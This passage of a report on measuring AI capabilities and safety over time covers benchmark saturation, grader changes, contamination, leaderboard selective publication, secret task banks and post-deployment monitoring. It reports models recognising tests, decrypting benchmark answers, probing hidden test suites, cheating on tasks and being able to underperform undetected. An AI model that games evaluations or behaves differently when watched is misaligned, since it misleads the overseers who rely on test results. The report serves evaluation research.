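Version 1.1 was close to saturation almost from the start. A model that solves nearly all of MMLU scores close to the maximum, but once a model solves many of the longest tasks, nothing bounds its estimated time horizon from above. Lee reports a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The figure before the correction was about 14.5 hours, and Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed it to something like 8 or 20. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it noted on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

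Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. METR pays them at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more. Fifty such tasks, with four attempts each, would cost at least $1.6 million, and few good programmers can leave their jobs for a month to be timed. This is why METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 long tasks and estimated the length of the rest. METR calculates that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, compared with a factor of about three for a single timed attempt.

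In November 2026 METR moved to a harder suite of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results for public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. METR also added tasks that require judgement, on which models remain weaker than on coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

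A doubling time from a new suite is easy to misread when compared with older ones. Version 1.1 gave 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, because the two figures cover different periods. If a harder suite gave 110 days, a reader comparing it with 131 would conclude that progress had sped up, while one comparing it with 89 would conclude that it had slowed. Settling the question would require comparing the same models over the same dates on both suites.

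### The trend holds up better than the levels

Two reanalyses in autumn 2026 tested how much METR's results depend on its methods. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks in version 1.1 of the suite. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a person takes to complete it. The paper instead estimated the shape of the line from the data and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On this suite, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes 3. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

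Their curve predicted results on tasks not used to fit it better than the straight line did, on all 12 measures they used. Switching to the curve changed horizon estimates most for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of those estimates moved outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. Both estimates for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 lie in the flat stretch of the curve, where a slight change in success can change the horizon a lot. The 57% fall in its estimated horizon may therefore reflect a small change in success.

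Nguyen and Fithian did not challenge the exponential trend. They plotted the models' abilities directly, without converting them into human time. After rescaling, this plot matched METR's chart almost exactly, which suggests that METR's chart shows relative ability reliably even where its labels in minutes and hours are doubtful.

The other reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), examined the human completion times. METR treats each time as exactly known, ignores the people who failed, and has few attempts for most tasks. Allowing for uncertainty in the times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by no more than 10% in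 any of these analyses.

If every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor, and the whole line on a logarithmic chart shifts without changing its slope. The slope changes only if the error grows or shrinks with the length of the task. Suppose measured horizons rise from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, which is four doublings, or one every four months. If METR timed unusually fast people on the long tasks, and an ordinary expert would need twice as long, the final horizon is really 32 hours. That makes five doublings, or one every 3.2 months. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias with the public data and asked METR for the figures.

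METR's own checks also show that the levels are uncertain. With about 230 tasks, the choice of tasks alone often leaves them uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. The fitted curve can also give a model a shorter horizon when its results are strictly better. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it never failed a task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The few failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and moved its midpoint toward longer tasks. As METR (2026) had noted in January, a curve with two parameters can't fit the easy and the hard tasks separately.

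The robust trend describes past results. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth curves to the version 1.1 data. All four fit about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Nguyen and Fithian add that, for tasks longer than a day, difficulty need not keep rising in the same way with the time humans take, so researchers will have to check this relationship again each time they extend the suite.

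### Joining many benchmarks into one index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, links different tests by applying the item-response idea to whole benchmarks. Epoch assigns each benchmark a difficulty and a discrimination, and each model an ability, choosing the values that together best reproduce all the scores. The benchmarks can be placed on a common scale because some models have been scored on more than one of them.

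Suppose a model scores 88% on an old benchmark and 50% on a new one. If the old benchmark's difficulty is set at 0 and both discriminations at 1, the 88% puts the model's ability at 2, and the 50% puts the new benchmark's difficulty at 2 as well. A later model is tested only on the new benchmark and scores 73%, which gives it an ability of 3. Its predicted score on the old benchmark is 95%.

The index can thus outlast every benchmark in it, provided that each new one overlaps with the last, but it has no natural unit. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) built a similar index from several mathematics benchmarks and made it comparable with the main one by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. A difference of 20 points therefore means only the distance between those two models. METR's series, by contrast, has a unit that is easy to understand but covers only tasks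 with a human completion time, as Nguyen and Fithian point out.

Near the top of a benchmark, the index depends heavily on the ceiling, the highest score assumed to be possible. For another of its measures, Epoch AI subtracts the score expected from guessing and divides by the range between that score and the ceiling. On MMLU, a ceiling of 93.5% gives GPT-4 an adjusted score of 0.90 and GPT-4.1 one of 0.95, which puts them about 0.8 units apart in ability if the discrimination is 1. Uncertainty about faulty questions could move the ceiling by 1.5 percentage points, and lowering it to 92% widens the gap by nearly half, to 1.2 units.

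The index also assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, and the meaning of that number depends on the benchmarks included. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on the main index, on its mathematics index and on METR's time horizons. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The first three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies have therefore trained hardest. Because Epoch fits all the values together, a new benchmark can change the scores of old models, so anyone who cites the index should record the version's date.

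Some analysts also convert the index into time horizons for models that METR has not tested. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared such conversions with company data on AI systems doing real work. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reported for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolating METR's trend would predict.

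Part of that gap may come from the conversion, which adds its own error. But the errors that the reanalyses found in METR's method are closer to a factor of two than to 33. More likely, the company figures measure something else. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR reports that AI agents do worse on messier tasks and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. If so, METR's trend is reliable for well-specified tasks, but no series is yet long enough to show the trend for ordinary work.

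### When the grader or the software changes

Tasks and models can stay the same while a score moves, because the software that runs the test has changed. With version 1.1, METR also switched from Vivaria, a system it had built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source one from the UK AI Security Institute. METR ran three models on both sets of tasks in both systems, with these time horizons in minutes:

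| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, probably because Vivaria's prompts and tools happened to suit them. On the new tasks the difference almost disappeared. Without the crossed runs, METR would have seen o3 rise from 94 minutes to 119 but missed the fall to 78 in between. The individual figures are noisy (the interval around 78 runs from 39 to 150), but crossing the runs is the right design, and it takes little work compared with writing new tasks.

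An AI grader is harder to hold constant than ordinary software, since its vendor may update it without changing its name. Suppose 2% of a system's answers are harmful. One grader catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones, so it flags 2.3% of all answers. Its replacement catches 95% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, so it flags 3.9%. The measured rate of harm rises by more than two-thirds although the system hasn't changed. Most of the increase comes from false alarms, because harmless answers are far more common.

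If evaluators know the share of harmful answers that a grader catches, $s$, and the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, $f$, they can recover the true rate:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{reported rate} - f}{s - f}$$

For the replacement grader, $(0.0386-0.02)/(0.95-0.02)$ gives 2% again. When harm is rare, a small error in $f$ has a large effect on the corrected rate. If the evaluators take $f$ to be 1.5% when it is 2%, they get a corrected rate of 2.5%. They should therefore estimate $f$ from a large sample of answers that people have checked are harmless, and whenever they replace a grader, they should have the old and new graders mark the same stored answers.

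AI may help grade tasks even when a program scores them. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag runs in which a model may have cheated, and human reviewers then decide whether to rescore them. If the language models get better at spotting cheating, more runs will count as failures, and the time horizons of new models will fall relative to those of old models unless METR rechecks the old runs.

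### The reading scores of 1986

The most instructive failure of this kind occurred in the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which has tested samples of American pupils since 1969. Its 1986 results showed that reading scores had fallen steeply since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds but hardly at all among 13-year-olds. Specialists doubted that a whole country's reading ability could drop so far in two years, or so unevenly across ages.

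The assessment had used anchor items, so pupils in 1986 answered many of the same reading questions as pupils in 1984. But the 1986 booklets presented the questions in a different order, alongside different subjects and with different time limits. Each change seemed minor, and the designers had assumed that a question is equally difficult wherever it appears.

In 1988 the investigators tested this assumption by giving the 1984 booklets to one random group of pupils and the 1986 booklets to another. Since the groups were equivalent, any difference between their results had to come from the booklets, and the booklets accounted for much of the supposed decline. The official reading trend now omits 1986. The average at age 17 was 289 in 1984 and 290 in 1988.

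Albert Beaton and Rebecca Zwick led the inquiry at the Educational Testing Service and published it in 1990 as *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. Beaton summarized the lesson as "When measuring change, do not change the measure." This is nearly the same as Smith's first law, but the reading scores show how much "the measure" includes. For an AI test, it would include the system prompt, task order, tools and time limit as well as the wording of each question.

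Schools keep changing what they teach, so the assessment could not keep everything fixed indefinitely and was split in two. The main assessment follows the curriculum and may change, while a separate long-term trend assessment kept its old booklets and procedures for well over a decade. When the trend assessment needed new booklets in 2004, its staff gave the old version to one random sample of pupils and the new version to another in the same year, and measured the difference before relying on the new one.

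## Preventing developers and models from adapting to the tests

The 1986 reading scores misled people because the testers had changed the test. A series of measurements of AI systems can mislead even if the testers change nothing, because test answers leak into training data (contamination), companies develop their models with a published score in mind, and models learn to recognise tests. In each case, the scores can improve while the property they are meant to measure stays the same.

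### When the answers leak

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report disclosed that several standard benchmarks had accidentally entered the training data, and Meta's Llama 2 report identified similar contamination. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026), an essay on AI oversight, uses these cases to explain why gains on public benchmarks became hard to interpret, since some reflected real ability and others only familiarity with the questions.

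Contamination shows up when scores rise faster on old tasks than on new tasks of equal difficulty. Suppose an early model gets 60% on 500 old tasks and 60% on 500 newly written ones, and a later model gets 80% on the old tasks and 68% on the new ones. Greater ability explains about 8 points of the gain on the old tasks. The other 12 points probably come from familiarity, since chance would rarely produce a gap that large.

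This comparison assumes that the early model had not seen the old tasks either. If it had, its 60% score was already too high, and evaluators who matched the new tasks' difficulty to that score made them too easy. The later model will then do well on the new tasks too, and the contamination will look smaller than it is.

A developer can build the comparison into a test from the start. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a set of jailbreak prompts, half of which came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. If the model resisted only the familiar attacker, it would do worse on the prompts from the unfamiliar one.

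Answers can also leak during the test. BrowseComp measures how well models find obscure information on the web. According to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026), its answers have appeared in academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues, where a model can find them while searching. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Clean training data would not have prevented either problem, so evaluators also need a log of what the model looked up.

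### Development aimed at the score

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks models by votes. A user types a prompt, reads two anonymous answers and picks the better one. A statistical model due to Bradley and Terry turns the votes into scores. On the usual scale, it gives the probability that model A beats model B as

$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(s_A-s_B)/400}}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two scores. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

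Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data covering 2 million of these contests and 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies privately tested many unreleased variants and published only the best score. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none. As the paper acknowledges, several of its authors work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

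The bias from publishing only a top score grows with the number of variants tested. If all the variants are equally good and each score has a standard error of $\sigma$, the best of 10 will be about $1.5\sigma$ too high and the best of 27 about $2\sigma$. To show the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The standard error was about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

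Private testing also gives companies data, because a company that serves its own model receives every prompt that Arena users send to that model. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. They also trained a model on mixtures containing different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. A large gain on one measure with little gain elsewhere usually indicates that a model was developed to score well on that measure.

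LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It noted that the two identical copies' margins of error overlapped. It also objected to a simulation in the paper because the researchers had chosen how widely the variants' scores would spread. The paper reports the simulation's result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink to zero as new votes came in. It also pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so a gain there would not necessarily carry over to the Arena.

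LMArena is right that the effect of luck shrinks as new votes accumulate, and its estimate of the effect's size is more believable than the simulation's. But LMArena says little in its reply about the unpublished scores. The blogger Simon Willison had made the same complaint about LMArena's first response, arguing that hiding results also conceals how well a company is doing at building useful models. The hidden results matter a good deal when scores are compared across years, because a company that tests one variant this year and 27 next year could gain about 22 points at first publication without having built a better model.

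LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. The fresh votes would correct for most of the luck involved in choosing the highest-scoring of many models. Singh and colleagues wanted every score published permanently, which would also let later analysts count how many models a developer had tested.

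### Models that recognise a test

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency learned that Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests. The company's software detected a test and changed how the car ran until the test ended. Laboratory results collected over the years would have consistently shown low emissions. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. Gasser and colleagues warn that an AI developer could similarly build a model to detect tests and behave differently during them, and that a model could also develop this behavior without anyone intending it.

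If models behave differently when they recognise a test, they can appear to be getting safer when they are not. For example, a model might comply with 4% of dangerous requests in real use but only 1% when it recognises a test. If it recognises 10% of the tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 3.7%. If a later model has the same two compliance rates but recognises 60% of the tests, they will measure 2.2%. The published rate will have fallen by two-fifths even though users are no safer.

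Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test. Evaluators count these remarks, and some also look for signs of evaluation awareness in a model's internal activity. The table draws on Fortune's *'I think you're testing me'* (2025), OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, and cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), which critiques Anthropic's latest system card.

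| Model | Test | What the evaluators counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic's automated assessment | Remarks about a test | about 13% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding work at OpenAI | Awareness in written reasoning | 9.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Deception and sabotage tests by Apollo Research | Awareness in written reasoning | 41.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's automated audit | Internal signs of awareness that shaped a choice | 43% |

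These four figures can't be read as a trend, because the tests and the counting rules differ. Comparisons within one method are more informative. Apollo, an outside evaluator, found awareness in 27.7% of samples from the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. Anthropic's audit measured rates of 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes awareness in Chinese models rising from near zero to almost the American level within months.

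How awareness affects behaviour is much less clear. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%, but for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used only one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

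*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the opposite direction, with six models doing worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its results substantially, and giving it a false purpose made them worse. A model might, for example, push past a warning because it thinks the test rewards persistence.

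Awareness can therefore make a system look safer or more dangerous than it is, so analysts cannot tell from its frequency alone which way to correct a score. cheema mainly criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size in its card. Apollo found low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra but did not treat them as substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because the model showed so much awareness and testing lasted only three days. OpenAI similarly suggests that evaluators can treat tests in which a model reasons about its grading much like contaminated ones.

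### A bank of secret tasks

The basic protection is a secret bank of tasks. A testing body writes many more tasks than one wave of testing needs, measures the difficulty of each, and draws a different sample for every wave. Because the tasks are secret, developers can't train on them and copies don't spread across the web.

The largest drawback of secret tests is that outsiders can't check the tasks. Researchers could count the errors in MMLU because its questions were public. With a secret test, everyone has to trust the evaluator about the wording, the answers and the choice of tasks. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on the risks of private evaluators, uses "private" for any evaluator that hides some or all of its process. The paper includes both Chatbot Arena and leaderboards that a company such as Scale AI curates itself.

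Hidden tests also become less secret as they are used. Evaluators usually reach a closed model through its developer's servers, so the company receives the tasks. A contract can forbid the company to keep them, but evaluators can seldom confirm that it has complied. The model may also search for the hidden parts of a test. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model put code into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. In another task, it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software, and the model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the runs in which it cheated.

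A limit on how often each task is used reduces this exposure. If every wave carries a 2% chance that a given task leaks, a task used in three waves has about a 6% chance of having leaked, and one used in forty waves has a 55% chance. The price of the limit is a much larger bank. For $W$ waves of $n$ tasks, with each task used at most $k$ times, the bank needs at least

$$B = \frac{nW}{k}$$

tasks. Quarterly waves of 2,300 prompts over ten years, with three uses each, require about 31,000. At $50 to write and check each prompt, that would cost roughly $1.5 million. The limit also conflicts with anchor items, which can link two versions of a test only if evaluators reuse them. A testing body therefore needs a large stock of anchors and should use each one in only a few links.

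After a task's last permitted use, the testing body can retire it on a fixed schedule and publish it with the marking rule and the models' answers, so that outsiders can look for errors. They will find any errors years late, but the body can still correct the old results. Retired tasks also help detect contamination. If new models improve more on recently published tasks than on sealed ones of the same difficulty, the body learns how fast published material reaches training data.

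Retiring tasks means that new ones are always needed, and some retired tasks, such as detailed requests for help with biological weapons, may be too dangerous to publish. Later models also learn what tests look like from the tasks that are published. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train and evaluate them*, suggests that developers filter descriptions of specific tests and oversight methods out of training data. The arguments for this are still mostly conceptual.

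Without a schedule for retiring tests, developers tend to drop them once they become too easy. OpenAI dropped two older tests of prompt injection, in which outside content carries malicious instructions, because recent models were scoring near the maximum. OpenAI also warns in its system card that readers generally shouldn't compare the scores with those in earlier cards. Under a planned retirement, the old test and its replacement would run side by side for at least one round of testing.

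### Sealing tasks before the test

Keeping test tasks secret lets a dishonest evaluator change them after seeing the results. Cryptographic commitment prevents this without revealing the tasks early. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. With a sound function, nobody can feasibly find two files that have the same fingerprint.

Before the test, the evaluator joins the task file $T$ to a long random number $r$ and publishes

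$$c = H(r \,\|\, T)$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means that one follows the other. When the tasks retire, the evaluator publishes $r$ and $T$, and anyone can recalculate $c$. The random number stops outsiders from guessing short tasks and checking their guesses against the fingerprint. To release tasks one at a time, the evaluator can fingerprint each separately and combine the fingerprints in pairs, then combine those results in pairs, until a single value remains to be published. With 31,000 tasks, proving that one of them belonged to the sealed set takes only about 15 additional fingerprints.

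A matching fingerprint proves only that the file hasn't changed since the evaluator published $c$. The tasks may still have been bad or leaked, and the evaluator may not have used them. An evaluator could also seal twenty files and open only the most convenient one, which would repeat the Arena's problem of selective publication. Numbering the seals and opening each on a date fixed in advance prevents this.

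Sealing a task takes almost no computing, but the file and the random number must be preserved exactly for as long as the seal lasts, because the check fails if one character of either changes. Hash functions can also become insecure over time. MD5, a widely used one from 1992, became unsuitable for this purpose in 2004, when researchers produced different files with the same fingerprint. A body that seals tasks for decades should reseal them with a newer function while the old one is still secure.

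### Comparing tests with real use

A sealed and never-used task can still look like a test. To learn what recognition does to the results, evaluators have to compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in use, as the road measurements did for Volkswagen. If $m$ is the rate in tests, $u$ the rate in use and $g$ the gap between them, then between two waves

$$\Delta m = \Delta u + \Delta g$$

As with METR's human completion times, an error distorts the trend only if it changes. OpenAI is starting to track this gap, according to Hsu and Arnesen, and a record of it over time could be as useful as the test scores.

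Developers can approximate real use before release by replaying past conversations with the new model. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, describes a method that removes identifying details from real conversations, keeps the opening turns and has the new model write what comes next. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra with 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's continuations for severe misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

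The replay was close to real use but distinguishable from it. An AI judge that had to pick the real record from a pair chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models. When OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model expressed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. Expressed awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though awareness that the models didn't express might.

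Comparing a model's behavior in tests with its behavior in use is difficult mainly because user conversations are private. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't see them. The company being tested therefore has the best evidence on whether the test still works.

### Whether inquiry should replace fixed measures

Gasser and colleagues doubt that better-protected tests can solve the problem. They start from the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that people who know how they are assessed optimise the measure instead of the goal behind it. They conclude that every measure becomes less reliable under enough pressure, and that replacing a benchmark only delays the problem. Overseers should therefore keep checking whether their measures still track what matters. This means using several measures instead of one score, evaluators with different incentives, regular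 independent reviews, and sunset clauses under which a benchmark lapses unless someone revalidates it.

An ordinary test does not change a model's weights, so the essay overstates how directly models adapt when it claims that they absorb the lessons of an evaluation while it is going on. Later models adapt because developers train them on the tasks, on similar tasks or on text about the tasks, or choose versions that score well. Keeping the tasks secret and limiting their use slows several of these kinds of adaptation, so a testing body has some control over how quickly its test becomes less useful. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, is stronger evidence for the essay's pessimism, because new tasks alone don't prevent it.

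Overseers also need to keep their tests stable enough to investigate them. The essay's warning signs include sudden saturation, shrinking differences between the best systems, and test gains that real outcomes don't match. An overseer can see these only by comparing results over time or across measures. A body that replaced its tests at every doubt would lose the record that shows their decay. The essay's example of the Hubble telescope supports this. Its mirror was about two microns out of shape but passed inspection with badly calibrated instruments, and the consistency of the error helped engineers work out what had gone wrong.

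A company can dispute a review panel's judgement about what counts as harm more easily than the result of a sealed test whose marking rule it accepted beforehand. Gasser and colleagues point to a US rule under which makers of AI medical devices submit a plan for later changes, but they give no results from it. That plan also depends partly on deciding in advance how the maker will validate each change.

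A long series of measurements can continue under a sunset clause if the clause applies to the tasks and instruments but not to the property being measured or the record of results. At each scheduled review, the testing body would compare results on old tasks with results on new ones, and behaviour in tests with behaviour in use. If an instrument failed these checks, the body would replace it and either link the old and new results or declare a break in the series.

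The body should also keep the test that tracks change separate from any test used to decide whether a product may be sold. The National Assessment of Educational Progress reports no scores for individual pupils or ordinary schools, so teachers have little reason to drill pupils on its questions. This separation will be harder for AI because a few companies build the leading models, and a published result can affect sales even if no regulator uses it.

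Under this arrangement, measurements of capability over time are likely to remain more reliable than measurements of behaviour. A model that recognises a mathematics test still has to solve the problems to do well. It could deliberately do badly, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do so undetected when instructed to. But a model that recognises a safety test may only have to behave well until the test ends. A falling rate of harmful behaviour in tests is therefore weak evidence of progress unless the same body also measures how the gap between behaviour in tests and in use has changed.

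## Monitoring systems in use and counting harms

Post-deployment monitoring is needed to learn whether an AI system's good behaviour in tests carries over to real use. It tracks both the system, which may drift, fail or come under attack, and people, who may suffer sudden harm or change slowly over years of talking to chatbots.

### Six kinds of monitoring

In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, held three workshops with officials, companies and researchers, and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-4) sorts the results into six kinds of monitoring.

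| Kind | What it checks | One obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Correct answers to compare with are often late, costly or missing |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | Logs lie scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Users ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | A model may behave differently when it is monitored |
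| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Rules keep changing and differ between countries |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people's lives | Harm may be too thinly spread to show in any one case |

Other obstacles affect every kind of monitoring. Practitioners had no agreed standards for what to measure or how. A developer often doesn't know how people use its model unless the business that built a product on it shares that information, which privacy commitments may forbid. Companies gain little by reporting their own incidents. Tracking performance over long periods takes extra logging. One participant complained that field studies could wait months for approval even when research-ethics rules exempted them.

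Rao and colleagues worked from notes of anonymous remarks, so they could list the problems practitioners raised but not measure how common each one was. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the published papers, which may mean researchers have neglected the subject.

Outsiders can do some functionality monitoring without a company's help. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) describes AI Watchman, a system that asks chatbots the same questions on hundreds of topics every week. In September 2025, while Texas legislators were debating a bill to restrict abortion medication, GPT-5's refusals on abortion-related prompts rose, then returned to normal a week later. A quarterly test would usually miss a change this brief, or one like OpenAI's short-lived sycophantic update of 2025.

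Metaxa and Engler call these results preliminary. With hundreds of topics a week, some refusal rates will jump by chance. Chatbots that remember their users may also give a test account different answers from those a particular user gets. Despite these limits, there is a case for testing regularly, because researchers can't fill gaps in the record later.

### Slow effects on users

Some harms never produce an event that anyone could report. If chatbots raised the share of users who become depressed in a year from 5.0% to 5.2%, there would be 200,000 more cases among 100 million users. No doctor could tell which patients had become depressed because of a chatbot. Researchers can find such an effect only by comparing groups of people over time.

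*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from a team at Google, argues that most safety tests look at single conversations and miss what builds up across many. In the team's example, a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation may be curious, but ten mentions spread over ten weekly conversations may point to a growing problem. The team wants researchers to collect conversations over long periods and pair them with established questionnaires on loneliness, dependence, well-being and thinking skills.

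Researchers can gather evidence of how chatbots affect people in three ways. Randomised trials can show that a chatbot caused a change, but they usually last only weeks, participants drop out, and people who know they are being watched may behave differently. Field studies use diaries or logs of real conversations to cover natural behaviour over longer periods. However, they can't easily separate the chatbot's effect from everything else in a person's life, and companies hold most of the logs. Simulated users are cheap and expose nobody to harm, but the simulations become unrealistic over long periods and can't reveal a risk that is absent from the model's training data.

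Mitchell and colleagues also propose using these measures as training rewards, so that models learn to leave people better off. This would expose the measures to Goodhart's law, since a well-being score estimated from users' messages may rise because users write differently rather than because they feel better. A long-term programme would need at least one measure that developers don't train on.

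Early trials mostly assigned people to use a chatbot. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes one by OpenAI and MIT, which compared voice with text and personal with non-personal conversations. A month-long trial in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that people's distress at being separated from the chatbot rose by 1.92 percentage points a week. It rose faster among people whose chatbot the researchers had adjusted to seek a relationship. At 1.92 points a week, it would rise by about 100 points in a year, so the increase must eventually slow, but a one-month trial can't show when.

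### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, reversed the usual design by taking AI away from people who already used it. Between May and July 2026, they randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages. Everyone answered the same questionnaires before, during and after the two weeks, plus short daily surveys. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks, not for company.

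Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group (p = 0.028). The 14-day group also met more people in person, and some participants described asking family or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in emotional state or broader well-being.

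The effect is much smaller than the 0.3 standard deviations that Zhao and colleagues designed the trial to detect, and it is only just statistically significant, so the estimate is rather uncertain. Participants also knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness. Random assignment is still an advantage over surveys, because lonely people may turn to AI more, which would produce a correlation in surveys even if AI had no effect on loneliness.

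The follow-up showed why researchers need usage logs as well as surveys. The 14-day group's self-reported AI use was 0.43 standard deviations lower than the one-day group's. Among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups didn't differ significantly in messages, sessions or time. Either the people who shared records were unrepresentative, or the 14-day group had cut down on other assistants, or people misjudged their own use.

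Trials from different years will be hard to compare unless researchers agree on questionnaires. OpenAI and MIT measured loneliness with an eight-question scale, while Zhao and colleagues used a different version. Researchers therefore need to put the two trials' loneliness scores on a common scale before comparing them, just as they would with scores from two AI benchmarks.

### Drop-out and changing populations

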